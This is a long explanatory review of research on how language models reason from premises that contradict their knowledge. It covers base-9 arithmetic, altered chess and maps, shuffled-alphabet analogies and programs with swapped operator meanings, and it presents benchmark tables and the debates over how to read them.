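# How reliably language models reason from premises that contradict what they know

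## What it means to reason from a false premise, and how it is tested

Reasoning from a false premise means working out what would follow if something untrue were true. People do it when they plan for an event that may never come, or grant an opponent's point for the sake of argument. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be asked to do the same, for example by adding two numbers as if people counted in nines or judging an argument as if cats were reptiles. This ability matters when people want a model to predict what someone with mistaken beliefs will do, or to judge a policy by its effects in situations that never arise. It also bears on a more basic dispute about how much models work out their answers and how much they recite answers to familiar questions, because the familiar answer is usually wrong when the premise changes.

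Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) give a short example in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*: "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" They count Italy as the correct answer, and a model must do four things to reach it. It must understand that the premise moves Paris to another country. It must override the stored fact that Paris is in France and use the supposed location instead. It must keep using the stored facts that the premise doesn't change, here that the Eiffel Tower stands in Paris (selective retrieval). Finally, it must combine the supposed fact with the stored one to draw the conclusion.

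A wrong answer rarely shows which step failed. A model would answer "France" if it had misread the premise, but also if it had understood the premise and used the old fact anyway, or had both facts available and failed to combine them. A right answer can also be misleading, because Italy is the only country in the question and a model could answer correctly just by repeating it. Yamin and colleagues therefore include questions in which the premise is irrelevant, such as "If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The correct answer is France, but a model that repeats the country in the question would answer Canada. They call the two opposite failures context-ignoring, where the model falls back on stored facts, and context-overfitting, where it follows the prompt blindly.

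### What a model stores and what it reads

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict each next word or fragment in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. Text about Paris mentions France so often that, to predict it well, the weights must encode something that works like the fact that Paris is in France. What the weights encode in this way is called the model's parametric knowledge. It isn't stored as a list of facts, so nobody can simply delete the entry about Paris. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) lists correcting such knowledge without the cost of retraining as one of the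 field's significant challenges.

A model's context is the text it is given, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the question. The premise about Italy is part of that context. Reading it does not change the model's weights, which favour France as strongly as before. The model therefore has to override that preference while computing its answer, and again at every later step that depends on where Paris is.

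Models often write some of those steps down. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, for instance that the tower is in Paris, that Paris is by assumption in Italy, and that the tower is therefore in Italy. Each line joins the context, so later lines can build on it. At first, researchers got chains of thought by asking for them with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Developers later built reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Most of the founding studies in this area are older than that and tested models without such training.

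### The gap between the usual task and the changed one

A notation from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, makes it possible to state exactly what a test changes and what it keeps. They treat a task as a function

$$f_w : X \to Y$$

which takes an input $x$ and returns the right output $f_w(x)$, given a set of assumed conditions $w$. Take addition. If $x$ is "45 + 36" and $w$ includes the usual base 10, the right output is 81. If $w$ has numbers in base 9, where the digits run only from 0 to 8 and one carries at nine, the right output is 82. The procedure is the same (add the columns, carry when a column is full) and only $w$ differs.

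The default condition, $w^{\text{default}}$, is the one used in most written examples of the task. A counterfactual condition, $w^{\text{cf}}$, is any condition that differs from it. Mathematicians already know base 9, for example, but it still counts as counterfactual because Wu and colleagues do not require the condition to be new to the model.

Now write $h(f, w, x)$ for the answer a model gives when its prompt describes the task, the conditions and the input. Its accuracy $A(w)$ is the share of test inputs for which $h(f, w, x) = f_w(x)$, and the default-counterfactual gap is

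$$G = A(w^{\text{default}}) - A(w^{\text{cf}}).$$

A model that got 95% of its sums right in base 10 and 60% in base 9 would have a gap of 35 percentage points. If the two versions of the task are equally hard, the gap indicates how much of the model's skill depends on the usual conditions. The gap is a crude measure and should be reported with both accuracies, because a fall from 40% to 5% is also 35 points but leaves almost no working ability, whereas the model in the example keeps a good deal. On yes-or-no questions, a model that lost the ability entirely would still score about 50% by guessing, so the gap could be at most about 50 points.

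If a model is told that all numbers are in base 9 and then gets a sum wrong, it may be unable to carry at nine, or it may have added in base 10 as if the premise weren't there. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues add a comprehension check, a much easier question that comes with the same description of the conditions and has a different answer in each condition. For arithmetic, they ask for the next whole number. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10, but the number after 17 is 18 in both, so asking about 17 would reveal nothing. If a model passes the check and fails the sums, it has taken in the premise, at least on the surface, but has trouble applying it. Failing the check is also a failure, but it makes a low score on the sums weak evidence about whether the model can add in base 9.

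The check is less precise than it looks in notation. Wu and colleagues use intuition to decide what counts as easier, and some checks require a little of the skill being tested. For example, with a made-up programming language that numbers list items from one instead of zero, the check has the model run a tiny program.

### Three kinds of test under one name

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" loosely, and at least three kinds of test go by it.

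Some premises are unfamiliar but don't contradict anything the model knows. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) take the opening sections of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and replace the people, places, dates and quantities with invented ones of the same type. They ask the same questions about both versions. Other tests invent the common nouns too. In an item from *How to think step-by-step* (2024), Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses and tumpuses are bright, so Max is bright. A model has no stored facts about lempuses to override. If it still does better with real names than with invented ones in the same structure, the difference is a familiarity effect.

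Other premises contradict stored knowledge, as the Paris question does. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) uses the premise "If cats were vegetarians" and compares the probability a model assigns to families feeding their cats cabbages with the probability it assigns to fish. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context contradicts what the model's weights hold. Whether a premise creates one depends on the model, so a careful experimenter first finds out what that model has stored. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) counts a statement as stored in a model only if the model gives it consistently across several wordings of the question and also rejects the alternative.

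The line between unfamiliar and contradictory premises is blurred. Replacing every name in the article on Apollo makes the text about an unknown programme, but if only half are replaced, the remaining real names call up facts that conflict with the invented ones. Tighidet and colleagues therefore test full and partial replacement separately. Yamin and colleagues have a different in-between case, in which heavy rain causes a boy called Timmy to eat vegetables. No stored fact contradicts this, but general knowledge makes it unlikely.

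A premise can also contradict an observed event. Suppose a caterer charges $20 a tray plus an unknown flat service fee, and ten trays cost $230. What would twelve have cost? The solver has to work out from the bill that the fee was $30, then change the number of trays to get $270. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) build problems of this type in *Executable Counterfactuals*. They follow Judea Pearl in dividing the reasoning into abduction (inferring the hidden circumstances from what happened), intervention (changing one thing while holding those circumstances fixed) and prediction. If the problem states the fee, the solver can skip abduction and simply calculate the price of twelve trays.

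By that standard, most tests with "counterfactual" in their titles, including those of Wu and colleagues, are not about counterfactuals, because nothing about base 9 is hidden. Vashishtha and colleagues make this criticism, but grant that many of the researchers never meant the word in its causal sense. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but it also matters in practice, because a model could be excellent at base 9 and still get the caterer's bill wrong.

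### Supposing a thing and learning it

A model may be given the statement that Paris is in Italy as a supposition or as a report, and it should respond differently to each. Philosophers commonly understand supposition as what *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) calls "provisional belief revision", which means temporarily treating a statement as true and adjusting one's other opinions to fit. According to Bonanno, in *Supposing versus learning*, someone who learns information that contradicts a belief, rather than just supposing it, also needs to explain why the belief was wrong.

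Supposing that something is true can lead to the opposite conclusion from learning that it is true, as in an example Bonanno borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In it, I believe that General Smith is a better judge of character than I am, that he sends only the brave into battle, and that Private Jones is a coward. If I suppose, for the sake of argument, that Smith sent Jones into battle, I conclude that Jones would run away, because he is a coward. But if I learn that Smith really has sent Jones, I should conclude that I misjudged Jones and that he will stand and fight.

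In English, the verb can show whether a premise is being treated as possibly true or as contrary to fact, as in two sentences from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, given that somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows. A supposition can also end partway through a text. In one version of Li and colleagues' test, the sentence about vegetarian cats is followed by one that begins "In reality", and the expected answer is again that cats eat fish.

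Some tests reward a language model for correcting a false premise, and others for reasoning from it. *CRiT-QA* (2026) contrasts two earlier collections of questions, CREPE, where the model should notice and correct a false assumption, and IfQA, where it should adopt a counterfactual one. A habit of correcting people therefore helps with the first but hurts with the second. Sun and colleagues test for both behaviors using longer texts. If a passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party, the model should repeat this when asked to report what the passage says, but disregard it when asked to draw on its own knowledge. Outside a test, the instructions may not make clear which is wanted. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) proposes that a model should resist a misleading text but follow an accurate one when its stored knowledge is out of date. Applying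 this advice requires already knowing which kind of text it is.

### What else can produce a gap, or hide one

The changed task may simply be harder. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and sums in base 9 are on average slightly longer than in base 10. Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. They give the example of playing a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician who knows the tune as a pattern of intervals can start on any note, but one who remembers it in its usual key has to recall the notes and then transpose them. Wu and colleagues lean towards seeing the second musician's slowness as a sign that the knowledge was tied to one key, rather than as a matter of difficulty.

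In tests that use invented names, closely matching the real and invented versions helps a lot in making their scores comparable. Tighidet and colleagues write rules for each text so that numbers still add up to their totals, dates stay in order, and lifespans remain plausible. They criticize an earlier test, CofCa, because its real and invented versions use different passages and questions, so any difference in scores could come from the questions.

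The opposite problem is that the changed condition may be in the training data. Programmers use base 16 every day, and outsiders cannot tell how much of any condition a model has seen. Prior practice shrinks the gap and makes the skill look more general than it is. Shortcuts have the same effect. If an experimenter makes a sensible argument about dogs silly by replacing "dogs" with "headphones", a model could in principle swap the word back and reuse a memorised answer. A cruder shortcut is to choose "cabbages" because it often appears near "vegetarians", whatever the sentence says about cats. The "In reality" version from Li and colleagues exposes this shortcut, because it keeps the word "vegetarians" but makes "fish" the correct ending.

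Finally, the "right" answer may be open to dispute. The notation assumes that $w$ is complete enough for $f_w(x)$ to have one value. That is true of a number base but not of "Paris is in Italy". If the border moved last night, the Eiffel Tower now stands in Italy, but if Paris had always been Italian, Gustave Eiffel's company might never have built it for the French world's fair of 1889. Philosophers call this Goodman's problem, after Nelson Goodman, who raised it in 1947. When we say that a match would have lit if struck, we assume that there was oxygen and that the match was dry, but we can't assume every actual fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. Context seems to decide which facts we may assume, as in a pair of sentences that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, he would have used the atom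 bomb, if we are discussing his brutality, or catapults, if we are discussing his choice of weapons. The problem is worse for open questions about history or society, and *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes many of them as underspecified, with several plausible courses of events. An examiner who marks a model wrong on such a question may only have held different facts fixed.

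## Arithmetic, music and games under changed rules

Number bases make a good test of reasoning from false premises because the right answer is never in dispute and wrong answers can be informative. In base 9, the columns of a three-digit number count ones, nines and eighty-ones, from right to left. To add 27 and 62, the solver starts with the ones column, where 7 and 2 make nine, and so writes 0 and carries 1. In the nines column, 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the solver again writes 0 and carries 1. The result is 100, meaning one eighty-one. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 in base 9 is 25, 62 is 56, and 25 + 56 = 81.

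A model that stays in base 10 has nothing to carry and answers 89, which can't be the answer to any sum in base 9 because base 9 has no digit 9. A model that switched to base 9 but forgot to add the carried 1 would answer 80. Only the first error is a sign that the model is still adding in base 10.

### Eleven tasks and four models

The founding study, by Wu and colleagues, used two-digit sums like this one and ten other tasks. Two involved programs in a version of Python that counts list items from one. In four others, models had to find the subject and verb in English sentences with scrambled word order, judge arguments with false premises, place objects on a map with altered compass directions, and draw things upside down or sideways. The two music tasks were to finger chords on retuned guitars and ukuleles and to recall notes of famous tunes in unusual keys. The two game tasks were to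 check chess openings from an altered starting position and to play the card game SET with one rule reversed. The models, all from the first half of 2023, were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. None was a reasoning model, but the study ran most tasks both with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step" in the prompt.

Wu and colleagues gave each model 1,000 addition problems in each base. Outside base 10, they kept only problems whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that ignored the premise would score zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without and then with the step-by-step phrase.

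| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3 / 60.2 | 23.4 / 38.6 | 100.0 / 98.2 | 38.4 / 56.5 | 63.0 / 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.3 / 12.6 | 6.6 / 9.8 | 100.0 / 99.0 | 3.8 / 2.7 | 17.7 / 17.7 |
| Claude 1.3 | 22.3 / 1.4 | 0.2 / 0.9 | 99.8 / 98.7 | 6.6 / 4.0 | 32.4 / 6.6 |
| PaLM-2 | 6.4 / 1.1 | 2.2 / 0.6 | 98.7 / 82.2 | 3.4 / 0.5 | 23.4 / 1.2 |

The four models look almost equally good at addition in base 10, but three of them can barely add in base 9. Writing out the steps helped GPT-4 in three of the four unusual bases but lowered its score by 22 points in base 8, and it nearly eliminated Claude's ability to add in base 16.

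GPT-4 outscored the other models on the comprehension check, which asks for the next whole number. It got 90% of these questions right in base 9 and 91% in base 11, so misreading the premise explains little of its gap. Claude got 47.5% in base 9. Half of the questions concern numbers ending in 0, such as 10, where the next number is 11 in base 9 as in base 10. A model that kept counting in base 10 would therefore score about 50%, and Claude may have done this.

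The contrast was starker in chess, where the models saw four-move openings, half of them legal, and had to judge whether each was legal. In the changed version, knights and bishops start on each other's squares, as they can in a real variant called Chess 960. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 judged 87.8% of ordinary openings correctly but only 53.6% of the changed ones, barely above chance. Yet it correctly answered every comprehension question about where the knights and bishops now stood. The other three models scored only 48% to 60% on ordinary chess, so their scores had little room to fall.

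In SET, players look for three cards on which each attribute (such as colour or shape) is either all the same or all different. Wu and colleagues reversed the rule for the number attribute, so that exactly two cards had to match. When GPT-4 was shown two cards of a set and asked for the third, its accuracy fell from 100% under the normal rule to 61% under the reversed one. Its accuracy fell much less on sentences with scrambled word order, from 76% to between 66% and 70%.

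When asked for code that would draw a house or a penguin upside down, GPT-4 often drew it the right way up. In the same pictures, it correctly moved a line, added as a comprehension check, from the top of the canvas to the bottom. GPT-4 could therefore apply the instruction to a line, which has no usual way up, but often failed to apply it to the house or penguin.

### Common conditions and close ones

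A changed condition can depart from the default in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can be rare, meaning that few texts use it, or it can be distant, meaning that it alters a lot. Number bases pull these apart. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest possible neighbours of base 10, but people seldom use them, whereas programmers have long used bases 8 and 16. If closeness mattered most, the models should have done best in 9 and 11. Without step-by-step reasoning, all four did better in 8 and 16. (With it, Claude scored slightly lower in base 8 than in base 11, but by then it was failing almost everything.)

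GPT-4's drop from 82% in base 8 to 23% in base 9 is also the study's best evidence that unusual bases are not simply harder. Adding in the two bases is almost equally difficult, so a difference in practice is a more likely explanation for the gap.

The evidence from guitar chords is more mixed. To play a chord, a player presses each string at a particular fret, and retuning a string changes which fret is needed. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, placed 42.5% of 120 chords correctly in standard tuning and 25.8% in drop-D, a popular tuning that lowers the bottom string from E to D. This was its best result among the altered tunings, which Wu and colleagues attribute to drop-D's familiarity. But raising the next string from A to B, a much less common change of the same size, gave 24.2%, only two chords fewer. They also report that, drop-D aside, accuracy generally fell as tunings moved further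 from the standard, though raising the bottom string by a single semitone, to F, gave only 12.5%. With so few chords, these results can't settle whether a tuning's familiarity or its closeness to the standard matters more. GPT-4 correctly named the first notes on every string in every tuning, so the results do show it failing to apply what it had grasped.

For the map task, a model read where three objects stood relative to one another and gave their coordinates. Normally north is up and east is to the right. The changed versions swapped two opposite directions, rotated the compass or shuffled it at random. An answer counted only if all three objects were in the right place. These are the percentages with step-by-step reasoning:

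| Model | Usual | North–south swap | East–west swap | Turn of 90° | Turn of 180° | Turn of 270° | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98 | 71 | 23 | 24 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 66 | 36 | 27 | 29 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude 1.3 | 85 | 50 | 71 | 30 | 49 | 11 | 39 |
| PaLM-2 | 84 | 95 | 80 | 38 | 91 | 38 | 54 |

GPT-4 was the best of the four models on the usual map and the worst on several of the altered ones, although it answered every comprehension check about the new directions correctly. PaLM-2 did better with north and south swapped than with the ordinary compass. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because some charting software measures height down from the top of the screen, so a model trained on code would have seen upside-down maps before. They also mention an explanation from earlier research on inverse scaling, which is that a larger model may do worse on a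 task that contradicts its training text because it follows that text more faithfully.

That reversal was an exception, since on most tasks the models that did best in the usual condition also did best in the changed one, and items that were hard in one tended to be hard in the other. If the models had only been reciting, their skill at ordinary tunes or SET would not have carried over to the changed versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in different proportions.

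### Longer sums and worked examples

If GPT-4 were recalling base-10 answers, longer sums should reduce its accuracy less in base 10 than in other bases. Wu and colleagues found this pattern when they lengthened the sums from two digits to four. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9 and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16.

Inferring memorization from the drop in accuracy on longer sums requires some care, because any unreliable procedure quickly becomes less accurate as it gets longer. If a model handles each column correctly with a fixed probability, doubling the number of columns roughly squares its accuracy. Squaring GPT-4's 38.6% accuracy on two-digit sums in base 9 gives 14.9%, almost exactly the 14.6% it scored on four-digit sums. Compounding errors are therefore enough to explain the fall in base 9. They are not enough to explain the results in base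 16, where the same calculation predicts 55%, or in base 10, where it predicts 96% but GPT-4 scored 83%. The base 10 result is slightly awkward for the idea that GPT-4 had stored the answers.

Worked examples raised accuracy more than step-by-step reasoning alone. When the prompt began with sixteen solved sums, GPT-4 scored 88.4% in base 9, 86.9% in base 11 and 88.7% in base 16. These scores were still 11 to 13 points below its 99.9% in base 10, and the gains from adding examples were levelling off. In base 8, a single example raised accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%, and sixteen raised it to 99.9%, the same as in base 10. This suggests that GPT-4 already had a good procedure for base 8 and needed only an example to use it. A single example lowered its accuracy in bases 11 and 16, possibly because these use letters as extra digits.

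### Reasoning models

Reasoning models might be expected to do much better, since they write out and check their work without prompting. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) questions whether small models trained on the output of larger ones do so when it matters. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made these small models by training existing ones of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on text from its reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3. R1's solutions double back and check themselves, while V3's go straight to the answer. The small models learned both styles but not when to use each.

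Nguyen and colleagues gave these models sums in unusual bases, worded as in the 2023 study, and found that they mostly went straight to the answer. When the researchers forced the chain of thought to open with "Okay", which tends to trigger slower, self-checking reasoning in these models, accuracy rose by up to 60%. Nguyen and colleagues call the models' usual behaviour under-thinking, meaning that the models have the ability but don't do the reasoning needed to use it.

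One of their transcripts shows the 8-billion-parameter model applying the premise correctly in the middle of a calculation and dropping it at the end. The model had to add 66 and 50 in base 7, where the right answer is 146. It added 6 and 0 to get 6, then 6 and 5 to get eleven. It noted that eleven is one seven with four left over, so it should write 4 and carry 1. But its final answer was 116, which is what 66 and 50 make in base 10. After "Okay", the same model converted both numbers to base 10, added them and converted the total back, then repeated the sum column by column, and answered 146 both times.

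More thinking doesn't always improve a model's answers. Asked for the capital of Greece, the smallest of the models answered Athens when its reasoning began with "The", but reasoned its way to Thessaloniki when it began with "Okay". To fix the problem, a developer therefore needs a model that detects when a premise has changed the kind of question it faces, rather than one that deliberates about everything.

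Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested longer sums in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, using eight open-weight reasoning models: four of DeepSeek's small models, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in two sizes. The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7. The base-7 addition prompts stated which digits exist and when to carry. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem, and Liu and colleagues counted the problems it never solved.

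In base-10 addition, every model solved every problem at least once in 32 attempts, at every length. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems. That is a substantial failure rate, since a single success counted as solving the problem. Part of this comes from multiplication being harder than addition, and part may come from Liu and colleagues cutting attempts off at 10,240 tokens (words or fragments of words). Attempts at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391 tokens, so some probably reached the limit before finishing.

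Repeated attempts also help distinguish low scores on tasks a model can do, but unreliably, from low scores on tasks it consistently fails. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest DeepSeek model was right on the first attempt only 8% of the time, but it solved 98% of the problems within 32 attempts. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, the same model never succeeded. A default-counterfactual gap measured on single attempts would be similar in both cases.

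All of these models are small or at least a year old, and are well behind the strongest models of December 2026. The results show that training a model to reason at length doesn't by itself remove its tendency to fall back on base 10. They don't measure the gap in the best current systems.

### A harder task or a stronger habit

Some errors look like plain slips, which gives some support to the objection that a changed task is simply harder to carry out. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) includes a case in which DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, added 411 and 421200 in base 5. It answered 422211 instead of 422111, getting one digit wrong. The model was working in the right base, since adding in base 10 would have given 421611.

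Researchers have argued over this objection most directly in work on letter-string analogies. In the ordinary version, "a b c" changes to "a b d", and the solver must change "i j k" in the same way, to "i j l". The changed version reorders the alphabet. If the new order begins h, q, d, w, k, then "h q d" changes to "h q w", and "q d w" should become "q d k". The rule is still to replace the last letter with its successor, but the successor is no longer the next letter in the usual alphabet. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), gave GPT-3 and human volunteers problems with a shuffled alphabet in which some steps also skipped a letter.

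Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the number of shuffled letters from 2 to 20 and added alphabets made of symbols. They tested people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models generally passed a comprehension check that asked for the letter before or after a given one, but their accuracy on the analogies dropped sharply once the alphabet changed. People's accuracy stayed about as high as before, according to the summary in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026). Lewis and Mitchell took the difference as evidence that the models' skill at analogy was less general than people's.

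Webb and colleagues, who had earlier argued that GPT-3 could solve analogies, replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). Finding a letter's successor in a shuffled alphabet requires locating the letter in a list and moving along it, and language models are bad at counting positions in lists. So they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting. GPT-4 then solved the shuffled problems about as well as people did, but it did much worse without code, in line with the earlier results. They concluded that the models had a specific difficulty with counting rather than a general inability to see analogies.

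The reply is convincing on the narrow point, because the program only did the counting. GPT-4 still had to work out that the last letter changes to its successor, and it could hardly have reached human accuracy without doing so. The reply is weaker as a defence of what models do unaided. The comprehension checks had already shown that the models could usually find one successor, so the trouble arose when they had to do it as part of a longer problem. With the ordinary alphabet GPT-4 didn't need code, presumably because it had seen the sequence so often that it didn't have to count. Its success there relied partly on familiarity, and changing the alphabet exposed a weak procedure. A default-counterfactual gap is meant to detect this sort of dependence, even if the missing skill turns out to be counting and not analogy. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* points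 out that nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI's models.

Difficulty of execution also fails to explain an experiment in which the model judged solutions instead of producing one. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, gave GPT-4 a problem in base 9 with two worked solutions, one correct and one that claimed to use base 9 but used base 10. For 75 + 48, the false solution says that 5 and 8 make 13 in base 9, when they make 14. Spotting this error takes a single one-digit sum.

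With four of the five prompts that Zeng and colleagues tried, GPT-4 was right only 20% to 22% of the time. Carelessness would have pushed its score towards the 50% expected from random choice, so a score this low means it systematically favoured the base-10 working. When the instruction asked for base 10 instead, the same four prompts gave scores between 64% and 87%. Zeng and colleagues had deliberately chosen sums that GPT-4 got wrong when given few or no examples, so the figures exaggerate how often it would misjudge base-9 sums in general, but they still suggest a bias towards base 10.

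The fifth prompt had GPT-4 first list what a good answer should contain and write its own solution, then compare the two, which raised its accuracy to 93.5%. As with the word "Okay", making the model do more of the work before it committed to an answer overcame most of the habit.

How well people would do in base 9 is less clear than the letter-string results might suggest, because Wu and colleagues tested no human volunteers. They suppose that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions when short of time, but could manage with time to reason and revise. Most adults would be slower in base 9. The fair comparison is with a person who has pencil and paper and can check their work. A reasoning model that writes thousands of words before answering comes closer to those conditions than GPT-4 did in 2023.

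### Rules that are new but contradict nothing

In 2026, models became much better at learning unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

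These scores show that language models can handle some rules they have not met many times in training. In one respect the games are harder than base 9 arithmetic, because the player has to discover the rules, while the prompt states the rule of base 9. But a player who finds out that touching a blue square opens a door has no earlier belief about blue squares to set aside. If the player loses track of the rule, no ready-made answer takes its place, and the game soon shows that something has gone wrong.

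A contradictory rule is harder in this respect because the old rule remains available at every step, is usually quicker to apply, and produces answers that look normal. The small DeepSeek model that worked out "write 4, carry 1" and then answered 116 knew how base 7 works. It failed because it slipped back into base 10, and nothing in the problem revealed the mistake.

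## Programs in which familiar symbols mean something else

A sum in base 7 gives a model two or three chances to slip back into base 10, but a computer program can give it hundreds, because the program may use the same changed rule repeatedly, with each result feeding into the next. Programs also let an experimenter change the rules precisely.

A programming language's syntax determines which programs are well-formed, and its semantics determines what a program does when it runs. Programmers mostly learn the semantics from manuals, examples and mistakes. A formal semantics is a complete list of exact rules that a person could follow to run any program in the language by hand, even if they had never seen the language before.

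One common style, small-step operational semantics, breaks a run into the smallest possible steps and has a rule for each. The rule for addition looks like this, slightly simplified:

$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 + v_2}{\langle v_1 \; \mathtt{+} \; v_2,\ \sigma \rangle \to v_3}$$

The part below the line describes one step in running the program. The program contains two values with a plus sign between them, $\sigma$ records the current value of every variable, and the arrow points to the value that replaces the expression. The part above the line shows how to calculate that value. The lower plus sign is a symbol in the program, while the upper one is ordinary addition. If we change the upper sign to a minus, "+" means subtraction in every program, though the programs themselves look the same.

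Take this short program:

```
x = 7 - 2
if x > 4 then y = 1, else y = 0
```

With the usual meanings, the program ends with x = 5 and y = 1. Now suppose that the minus sign means addition and that ">" means "less than". The first line then sets x to 9, and the second sets y to 0 because 9 is not less than 4. Applying only one of these changes gives a different result again. A model that added but compared in the usual way would end with x = 9 and y = 1, and one that subtracted but reversed the comparison would end with x = 5 and y = 0.

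Programmers can redefine familiar symbols. In Python, a few lines of code can create a type of number for which 10 + 3 gives 7. Researchers have used such changes to test language models since at least 2023, when Wu and colleagues tried a version of Python that counts from one. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tested models on programs that swap Python's built-in names, so that, for example, `print` measures length and `len` prints. The models didn't recognize the swaps, and larger models did worse. This fits the inverse-scaling explanation of GPT-4's trouble with altered maps. Three years later the pattern looks different, because the models that handle changed symbols best are among the strongest.

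### Swapped symbols and invented ones

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents PLSemanticsBench, the fullest test of this kind. The benchmark's programs are written in a simplified version of C. The prompt gives the model a program and the complete rules of the language, then asks it to act as the interpreter and work out the final value of every variable. An answer counts as correct only if all the values are right.

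Each program comes in three versions. The standard version uses the usual rules. In the swapped version, six pairs of symbols trade meanings: plus with minus, times with divide, "less than" with "greater than", "and" with "or", and two more pairs of comparisons. In the invented version, characters from Caucasian Albanian, a rarely seen script, replace the operators and words such as "while" and "break". Only the swapped symbols contradict what the model has learned, because the invented ones have no learned meaning.

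The prompt also includes a small worked example, a program that adds 10 and 23 to get 33. In the swapped version, the program uses a minus sign for this addition.

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, seven of them reasoning models. The table shows what percentage of 162 short programs each model got right under small-step rules. People had adapted the programs from published coding problems. The four models without reasoning training have two scores, the first for a direct answer and the second with a chain-of-thought prompt. "DeepSeek" marks models trained on R1's output, like those in the base-7 tests.

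| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped symbols | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 58 | 2 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25 / 77 | 5 / 2 | 12 / 48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 / 69 | 4 / 3 | 19 / 33 |
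| Qwen2.5 14B | 28 / 68 | 6 / 4 | 8 / 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 / 65 | 6 / 3 | 8 / 27 |

The top four models score within two points of one another on the usual symbols but are 91 points apart on the swapped ones. A high score on the usual symbols therefore reveals very little about whether a model is using the rules in its prompt, since it can rely on its knowledge of ordinary C. Alibaba's QwQ 32B got 93% of the programs right when the prompt contained no rules.

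Misunderstanding the notation explains little of this. The researchers tested comprehension by having models match each rule to one of five plain-English descriptions, using the usual symbols, swapped symbols and invented ones. Most models scored close to 100%, and the weakest results were around 80% to 90%. QwQ could therefore match a rule to its meaning but still fail to apply it when running a program, much as GPT-4 correctly identified where the chess pieces stood but misjudged the openings.

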